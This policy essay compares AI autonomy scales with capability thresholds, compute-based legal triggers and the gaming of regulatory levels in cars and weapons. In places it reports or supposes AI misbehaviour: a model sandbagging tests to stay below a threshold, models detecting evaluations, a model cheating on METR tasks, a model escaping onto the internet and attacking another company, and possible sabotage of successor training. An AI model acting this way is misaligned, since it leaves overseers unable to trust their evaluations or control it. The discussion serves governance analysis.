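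Feng and colleagues concede much of this. When they discuss capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which some AI developers require stronger safeguards, they compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a Level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so. They conclude that the two pose similar risks. They also list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem, and worry that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user to gain more freedom. They answer that a developer can restrict an agent's tools as well as its autonomy, and that a certificate would be valid only for the tools the certifier examined.

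Cihon and colleagues reply similarly, by scoring impact separately. They ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and say the answer may depend on the kind of action that follows. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale may help less than it seems to, because if a person has to decide before an agent's output takes effect, the environment counts as mediated, which lowers the efficacy score. A person who approves the database agent's actions with a careless click could therefore make it look safer on two scales.

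Interface's liability scheme would help decide who compensates the customers, and the prospect of paying might make the user more careful next time. The objection applies less to Mitchell and colleagues because they oppose only the top level of autonomy. They say the risks of semi-autonomous agents depend partly on the task and the kind of human involvement, and they warn that an agent connected to a bank account could empty it.

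IMDA ties approval to the action, so an agent that otherwise works alone should still need a person's consent to permanently delete data. It recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests asking for a written reason before an especially risky approval. These measures might have made the user pause at the forty-first request. IMDA also advises companies to give an agent only the access it needs, and to block a forbidden tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. Without the ability to delete the database, the agent could not have done so even with the user's approval, and its autonomy level would have been the same.

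## The case for triggering rules on capability

A company can take away its agent's permission to delete a database within seconds, and someone in a hurry can restore it just as quickly. The model's skill with databases took months of training and remains whatever the permissions are. The developers of the most powerful models therefore tie their strictest safeguards to capability thresholds, which apply regardless of what a model is permitted to do.

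Suppose a developer lets its best model act only when an engineer approves each step, and hackers working for a foreign government copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The hackers can then use the model's skills without the approval step. On a scale of granted autonomy, the model would have ranked near the bottom until they switched it on. A customer who tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions also gets skills that the developer meant to withhold.

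Safeguards also take time to build. Security that can keep out a government's hackers may take years, while a manager can decide in an afternoon to let a model run unattended. A developer who waited for that decision before working on security would start too late. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability so that designers can choose how much freedom an agent gets, but someone who steals the model can make that choice too.

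### From self-copying models to automated research

The first thresholds were about models surviving on their own. OpenAI's original framework, published in December 2023, had a "model autonomy" category. A model would reach its highest level if it could earn enough to keep itself running and copy itself, escape from the company's servers, or do AI research without human help. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves. Anthropic called its version autonomous replication and adaptation.

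In October 2024, Anthropic changed that threshold so that a model reaching it would get more tests but would not automatically need stronger safeguards, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It no longer believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, justified the next tier of protection. The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

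OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. The Decoder reports that OpenAI now tracks AI self-improvement alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. It treats autonomous replication as a "research category", a label for risks it does not yet understand or cannot test well. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Google DeepMind had dropped its self-copying threshold two months earlier.

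Anthropic concentrates on AI research because it expects models to be good at this work and finds it easier to assess than research in fields such as energy or robotics. It also thinks that faster AI research could bring about every other danger very quickly. These are good reasons to prioritize AI research, but a model that was a mediocre researcher and very good at renting servers with stolen credit cards could still spread without reaching any research threshold.

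### The thresholds and what follows from them

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and in May 2026 it said the framework was still the foundation for managing its most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's entries below come from the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025.

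| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, probably because of automation | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, published risk reports |
| OpenAI: High self-improvement | The model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Safeguards before deployment |
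| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind: research acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Security at about level 3 of the five defined by the research organisation RAND |
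| Google DeepMind: research automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security at about RAND's level 4, meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers |

Anthropic counts a cost as competitive if it is within five times what its staff cost. Its other test is whether progress has doubled. Suppose developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a 9-fold gain. Two years at that rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if that gain comes in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because that does not necessarily double progress.

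Progress has to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models. In July 2026 the company decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools merely kept up a pace that would otherwise have fallen, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without them. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, in which AI makes AI research faster and faster, and Anthropic admits that this has been hard to define.

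Anthropic may be close to the threshold. In October 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR studied the company from the inside. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. These estimates don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because progress must also look likely to accelerate further. Outsiders can't easily check either condition, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

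Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

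The burden of proof has also shifted. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. Now the automated-research threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is, so doubt no longer has to lead to stronger safeguards. Some of those safeguards are also now public goals, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments.

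One of the two tests for OpenAI's Critical threshold requires that models improve as much in about four weeks as they did from o1 to o3, and that this pace last several months. By the time OpenAI could confirm this, it might have gone through several generations of self-improving models. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could give earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says OpenAI has not explained how to recognise one. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

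A dispute over OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold shows how much room such wording leaves for interpretation. In July 2026 one of the company's models exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's code, got onto the open internet and attacked another company. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought that Critical might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model. Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out causes more false alarms than waiting for proof, but it also catches more dangerous models in time.

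### Measuring ability in human working time

To apply any of these thresholds, developers need evidence of what a model can do. Anthropic's early autonomy tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR turned the same idea into a scale. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that a model is predicted to complete with 50% probability.

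METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

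Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, a 16-fold drop. METR uses a logistic curve, on which the odds fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, so each doubling halves the odds.

| Length of task for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
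|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The curve here is *p* = 1 / (1 + *t*/4), where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length in hours. The model's 50% horizon is four hours, but its 80% horizon, which matters more to someone who needs reliable work, is only one hour. The real calculation works the same way but fits the curve to results from more than 200 tasks.

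GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but it did not have a 50% chance of success on every task of about that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR published new time-horizon values on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

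The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) had warned in March that its choice of tasks alone could often make a horizon wrong by a factor of two in either direction. At the time, it had about 230 tasks, none of which took a person more than 30 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long they would take people.

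A tenfold increase in an AI model's time horizon can be much harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Cheating can have a larger effect than all these corrections. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks in June 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's result as about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. A rule that took effect at 40 hours would have covered the model unless METR counted cheating as failure.

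A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person needs, and models usually finish much faster. This matters for autonomy scales because the name can wrongly suggest that a model with a week-long horizon can work unattended for a week. METR's human testers are also new to each task, so they take longer than an employee who already knows the code.

Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, while much real work has neither. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch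 AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can do demanding technical work, but weaker evidence that it could replace a research team, the capability that the top thresholds cover.

### Computing power as a legal trigger

METR's curve would be hard to write into a statute. European and Californian lawmakers instead used the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which developers can estimate before training starts. They reasoned that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable.

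The EU AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it ties to high-impact capabilities. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, just above the threshold.

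The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. If the presumption stands, the developer has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

Autonomy plays only a small part in this, since the Act's definition of an AI system covers almost any degree of autonomy. But the Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold, based on the seven criteria in Annex XIII. One concerns tests of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Others cover the model's size, training data and number of users. The Act has no scale for autonomy, so officials would have to choose one or make a general judgment.

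California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU threshold, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would exceed only the EU threshold. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The state therefore sets the computing threshold but leaves the capability thresholds to the companies.

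SB 53 addresses human supervision in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in certain ways. These include a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's or user's control. An unsupervised agent running on a small model could do the same damage, but its developer would have no duties under this law.

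Both laws are based partly on the companies' own policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The laws have also influenced company policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to match the Californian and European requirements, has risk tiers for loss of control.

Computing power is easy to count, but it becomes a less reliable measure of a model's abilities as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations to train today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would have the same abilities but fall far below California's threshold. The Commission can adjust the European threshold, and California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

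### Weak models with wide permissions

Suppose a small clinic connects a cheap, two-year-old model to its prescription system and lets it send repeat orders. The model confuses two patients with the same surname, and one of them gets the wrong heart medicine. The model is far below every threshold described above, as it would be if the clinic used it only to draft letters. The danger comes from the permission to send orders and the setting, which don't change the model's abilities.

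Capability thresholds do not measure the quality of supervision. One clinic might have a pharmacist read each of the model's orders before it goes out, while another has a receptionist approve them all at the end of the day. A rule based on the model's capability would treat the two clinics alike, although the first is much more likely to catch a mistake.

Developers can fairly reply that they wrote these thresholds for much larger disasters. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the company addresses other harms through its usage policy and other work. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By that standard, the thresholds don't fail when they miss the clinic. But a government that copied them as its only rules for AI agents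 would miss most of the accidents that agents are likely to cause.

Anthropic has also conceded part of the objection by making one trigger in its policy depend on access as well as ability. The policy's table is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. These systems meet the threshold with only a "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and for subterfuge. The main worry is a model inside an AI company that could sabotage the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. A copy of the same model used only to write advertisements would not meet this description.

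### Models that recognise tests

An inspector can often read an agent's permissions from its settings, as Cihon and colleagues did. Ability is harder to inspect, because testers have to infer it from what a model does, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. If the model in the worked example deliberately failed every task longer than two hours, METR would estimate the model's horizon at about two hours instead of four. The model could then seem to be below a threshold it had already crossed.

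OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect instead of acting as it would in daily use. Testers can no longer assume that a model takes their test for ordinary work, although recognising a test does not prove that the model changed its behaviour or hid abilities.

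According to AIAIAI.FYI, Anthropic replies that fixed tests are only one of its checks. It also monitors models during training and when its own staff use them, and it uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour. A model should be less likely to mistake real work for a test. However, Anthropic can gather evidence from internal use only after the model has started working inside the company, which is where it expects the danger of sabotage to appear first.

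Monitoring is also getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that monitoring typically means having one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Developers who rely on monitoring because tests have become less reliable may therefore find that it has the same problem.

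Anthropic plans to examine models' internal workings as well as their answers, and to have people try to defeat its auditing methods. For models that cross the automated-research threshold, it recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. An advantage of its test of doubled progress is that it depends on how fast the company's research is moving, so a model would have to slow that research to distort the result, whereas it can fail an exam on purpose.

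## What happens when a level brings legal duties

A model that fails a test on purpose might be rated below a threshold it has already crossed. People have easier ways to keep a duty from applying to their machines. Carmakers assign levels to their own cars, and the Pentagon and the AI developers write many of the rules they have to follow.

### How a line attracts systems

Several duties in French labour law begin when a firm has 50 employees, and far more French firms report 49 employees than 50. Some stop hiring at 49, and others may be undercounting. When an autonomy level brings a legal duty, it can likewise lead developers to keep their systems below that level or report a lower level than the true one.

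Suppose a new duty applies to driving features from Level 3 upwards. A carmaker can relabel its feature as Level 2 without changing the software. It can redesign the feature so that a driver actually has to watch the road. Or it can persuade officials to change the threshold or weaken the duty.

Whether a company accepts the duty, redesigns the product, labels it falsely or tries to change the rule depends partly on cost. If the duty would cost $10 million and a redesign would lose $4 million in sales, the redesign is cheaper. A false label costs nothing unless someone notices. With a 10% chance of a $50 million penalty, its expected cost is $5 million, so the company would still redesign. If inspectors catch only one false label in 20, the expected cost falls to $2.5 million and false labelling becomes the cheapest option. A company with many affected products has more reason to spend money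 on changing the rule, because one change covers them all.

A cluster of systems just below the line is therefore not proof of cheating. Redesign may be what lawmakers wanted. If they imposed the duty because they worried that nobody was watching the road, that reason no longer applies to a car that keeps its driver watching. Relabelling a system, however, leaves the danger unchanged. Changing the rule may also leave the danger unchanged, or it may rightly remove a bad rule.

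### The Level 2 loophole

In *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety researcher who wants to replace the SAE levels, accused carmakers of gaming regulators in two ways. He said they promoted J3016 as a basis for safety rules, although it is explicitly not a safety standard. He said they also used what he calls the "Level 2 loophole", putting test versions of autonomous vehicles on public roads with a person at the wheel and describing them as driver assistance.

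California's testing rules gave companies a reason to classify a car as Level 2. A company testing a Level 3, 4 or 5 vehicle needed a permit, trained test drivers and $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover. It had to report collisions within ten days and report each year how many times its drivers took over. None of these rules applied to a Level 2 car, which any customer with a licence could drive.

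Uber tried this argument in December 2016, when it began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit. It said the cars were not autonomous under California law because, like a Tesla on Autopilot, they could not drive without a person monitoring them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within a week. The permit cost only $150, so the reporting duties were the more serious burden.

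Uber was relabelling its cars, at least by SAE's definitions, since a test driver does not lower a prototype's level. It then moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018 one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian in Tempe while the test driver was looking at her phone. California's permit would have made Uber accountable for how it trained and supervised its drivers, though it might not have prevented the crash.

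In 2021, Koopman proposed that regulators distinguish test platforms from finished products that work like cruise control, and hold the test platforms to J3018, SAE's guidance on testing prototypes safely on public roads. This depends on knowing which cars are test platforms, which a company would dispute.

His later proposal avoids the question of intent by relying on behaviour that anyone can check. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) proposes classifying any Level 2 feature that can turn at an intersection or use a motorway ramp as Level 2+ and regulating it like Level 3. Koopman draws the line there because, he argues, a car that handles whole journeys almost perfectly lulls its driver, who then has to spot a rare mistake within seconds. He thinks such a car may need to stay safe by itself for 10 or 30 seconds, or longer, while the driver recovers.

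Barbara Wendling of the SAE committee would object that there is nothing between Levels 2 and 3. That is true of who is driving, but lawmakers can draw a line wherever the danger changes. A more practical problem is that carmakers would respond to the new line too. One might make the driver press a button before each turn and argue that the driver had chosen the new road. That would still be a poor reason to reject the proposal, because a driver has to be awake to confirm every turn.

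### Tesla's level and Tesla's names

Tesla is a harder case than Uber. In late 2020 its lawyers told the DMV that its feature for city streets was Level 2 and would remain so when customers received it. The DMV accepted this, but in January 2022 it told Tesla that it was reconsidering, after software updates, videos of dangerous driving and federal investigations. In 2026 the software in Rohullah Hashimi's car was still Level 2.

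The classification is easy to defend for the product Tesla sells, because the driver has to keep watching the road. Koopman objects that Tesla has also promised for years to turn customers' cars into robotaxis, so each of those customers may be an untrained test driver for a Level 4 product. Both descriptions fit the same software, and because J3016 relies on the designer's intention, it offers no good way to choose between them when a company intends one product now and another later.

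Tesla's use of its California testing permit suggests how much a system's label matters. From 2020 to 2024 the company reported no autonomous test miles in the state, while its customers used its supervised driving software there every day. In July 2025 it began a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area with an employee behind the wheel, and it did not need the permits that Waymo needs to carry passengers in driverless cars. Tesla's activity was clustered below the level that brings these legal duties, but this doesn't show that Tesla mislabelled anything, because a car with a driver supervising it does differ from one without.

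The DMV has instead acted against Tesla over the names of its software. In 2022 it accused the company of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the finding but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. By then Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to the name of its Full Self-Driving software. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so neither suspension would take effect. Tesla then sued to overturn the finding.

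Tesla had reason to make its cars sound autonomous to customers, who would pay more for them, and to tell regulators that the cars weren't autonomous, which meant fewer requirements. The SAE level helped the state because Tesla, having told officials that the software was Level 2, could hardly maintain that a name promising full self-driving was accurate.

In Europe, Tesla has gone further and now sells the software as "Tesla Assisted Driving", after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). American customers still buy "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and private lawsuits may do less to change the name there. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, a federal appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's claims that its cars could fully drive themselves,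 because there was no proof that all the customers had seen the same statement on its website. Those customers may still sue individually, but few will pay a lawyer to recover the price of an optional feature.

None of these disputes moved Tesla's software into a class with heavier legal duties. They led to a more accurate name, which should help buyers, but did not change the testing rules.

### One crash, two reporting duties

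In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as Levels 3 to 5. This reduced what a company could gain by labeling a system Level 2 instead of a higher level.

A crash counts under the order if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't evade the order by programming the software to hand control back to the driver one second before a crash.

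The duties were still unequal. For both groups, companies had one day to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, a tow truck took the vehicle away, or the vehicle hit someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies with Level 3 to 5 systems also had to file monthly reports of minor crashes, because no driver was supposed to be watching and the government had very little experience with such vehicles.

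NHTSA loosened the order in 2025, effective that June. Companies now had five days to report serious crashes. A Level 2 crash no longer had to be reported just because the car was towed, and Level 3 to 5 companies could leave out minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. If a driverless car and a Level 2 car each hit a parked van and had to be towed, but nobody was hurt and no air bag went off, only the driverless car's company would have to report its crash.

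This widened the gap between the labels, and Tesla had the most to gain. From July 2021 to mid-May 2022, companies reported 392 crashes of cars using Level 2 systems, and 273 of them were Teslas. These counts don't show that Teslas crash more often, because Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while some other makers may never hear of a crash. The order also doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so, as Koopman points out, nobody can calculate reliable crash rates from the public data.

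Reuters reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to abolish the reporting requirement, which Tesla opposed. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, was then one of Trump's closest advisers. NHTSA kept the requirement and explained the changes as a way to cut repetitive paperwork and concentrate on useful reports. That explanation easily justifies longer deadlines, but dropping the tow-away reports is harder to defend, since a crash that disables a car can reveal a software fault even if nobody is hurt. The change plausibly serves NHTSA's stated purpose and also appears to benefit Tesla, and the published order cannot show which mattered more to the officials who wrote it.

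### A review that no weapon had to undergo

Carmakers have to persuade an outside regulator, but the Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09, decides which of its weapons need senior review under it, and carries out the review itself. In 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo the Senior Review".

Officials said much the same in 2022 and then stopped answering. Human Rights Watch recorded that when campaigners asked in January 2023 whether the old directive had ever led to a review, an official said he could not comment on individual weapons. That August, a senior Pentagon expert said the process had started but was classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), which also reports the Pentagon's repeated refusals to say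 more. By March 2026, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

There are several explanations for the empty record up to 2022, and they have very different implications.

Gregory Allen of CSIS thought the review had deterred people from seeking approval. A proposal had to meet 11 extra requirements before the senior officials would sign it. He thought perhaps the strongest proof of the process's rigour was that no Pentagon organisation had even tried. But there would also have been no attempts if nobody had wanted such a weapon, so their absence can't prove rigour by itself.

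Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, describes the review as a simple checklist of things any weapon should be able to do. He also thinks people held back, but because they misunderstood the directive. Horowitz (2025) recalls in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that many people inside the Pentagon believed it banned autonomous weapons altogether. He has an interest in defending his office's work, but others have given examples of the confusion. In 2021, a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that policy obliged him to keep a human in the decision. Allen pointed out that the directive allowed the kind of system the colonel was discussing and exempted it from senior review.

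The colonel was staying below a limit that did not exist. This was a kind of redesign, but hardly gaming, because he gained nothing from it. If many officers did the same, the directive may have prevented some dangerous weapons and some useful defences without anyone examining either.

Exemptions also explain part of the record. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980 to shoot down missiles, can pick its own targets in automatic mode. It never needed the senior review because the directive exempts such defensive weapons. The 2012 drafters wrote the exemption to cover weapons the armed forces already owned and trusted. Horowitz justifies it by arguing that the ordinary checks are enough for these weapons.

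The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. The human supervisor of a defensive weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the weapon, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment became exempt as well. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn imagines a robot dog that carries supplies and has a cannon for self-defense. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval, provided it was not targeting people, although tanks usually have people inside. The institution that bears the duty reduced it without having to convince anyone else. It may have had good military reasons, since jamming makes it hard to keep a supervisor beside every gun.

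The 2023 text also closed a gap by requiring senior approval for an autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one, unless an exemption applies. Human Rights Watch notes a criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because they entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft and received weapons later. The added requirement suggests that the Department of Defense was not only trying to escape its own rule.

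Perhaps no qualifying weapon had reached the review. The directive doesn't cover laboratory work, prototypes or field experiments, and in early 2023 the most advanced projects, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still at one of those stages. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service similarly explained the empty record by saying that the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. A programme could also stay experimental longer than necessary, but no public evidence shows that one did.

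In June 2026, a Pentagon official gave NOTUS a simpler version for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. If the official meant that a person always chose the target, no weapon would ever have qualified. That claim is hard to reconcile with a Phalanx in automatic mode, so it does little to explain why the record is empty.

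The last possibility is that officials waived the review. Breaking Defense thought the 2019 statement left room for this, because a weapon with a waiver might not count as "required" to undergo the review. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, but those notices will not show whether officials granted any before 2019.

On this evidence, exemptions, misunderstanding and a shortage of finished weapons explain the early years well enough, with little sign of deliberate mislabelling. For the same reasons, the senior review did not stop or correct a single weapon for about a decade. Since 2023, secrecy has kept outsiders from judging the record.

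### Anthropic and the promise to pause

AI developers have even more control over their own duties, because they write the threshold, run the tests and decide what follows. In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. The third version, released on 24 February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment.

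Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while its rivals carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that testing had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It added regular risk reports and kept a narrower intention to delay development if Anthropic was clearly ahead and the danger was great.

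The critics' best argument is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals refuse to. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. If it would stop only when it could do so without falling behind, its promise gave little assurance to the employees and lawmakers who had relied on it. Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft of the new policy, told *Time* magazine he worried that without sharp thresholds, danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the new safeguards as lower and so broadly worded that people could interpret them in many ways.

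Opinio Juris connects Anthropic's decision to drop a promise about training new models with its dispute with the Pentagon, which was then threatening to name the company a supply-chain risk. Despite the timing, the connection seems doubtful, because dropping that promise would have been an odd concession and Anthropic did not give way on its safeguards against autonomous weapons.

Anthropic dropped its entry-level researcher threshold in the same month that it reported difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic had already decided to publish sabotage risk reports for its strongest new models, which was much of what crossing the threshold would have required. Dropping the threshold therefore relieved it of less than the timing suggests.

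Anthropic made a smaller change shortly before it first applied its third tier of safeguards, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It made the tier easier to meet by narrowing its security standard, which no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Yet Anthropic applied the tier as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it.

Other developers have also made their commitments depend on what their rivals do. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. The conditions for doing so included publicly acknowledging the change and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

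Three competitors revised their promises in the same direction within about a year, and competition is the obvious cause. Anthropic changed a rule that restrained its own conduct. It published the change with its reasons, and did not hide a model's abilities or give it a false label. One can reasonably accept Anthropic's account of the competitive race and still conclude that its earlier promise failed when it was about to become burdensome.

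### Records that could settle the argument

To find out why a system was classified below the threshold for legal duties, investigators would need records from before anyone settled on its level. A company's public explanation comes later, when everyone involved knows which answer would cost the company less.

| Case | Records that would suggest avoidance | Records that would suggest honest classification or a justified revision |
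|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving software | Plans that use customers to test a future driverless product | Safety analyses that assume a watching driver for as long as the product is on sale |
| Senior review of weapons | Proposals that changed their stated purpose, but not their software, after someone mentioned the review | Early designs in which an operator always selected the target |
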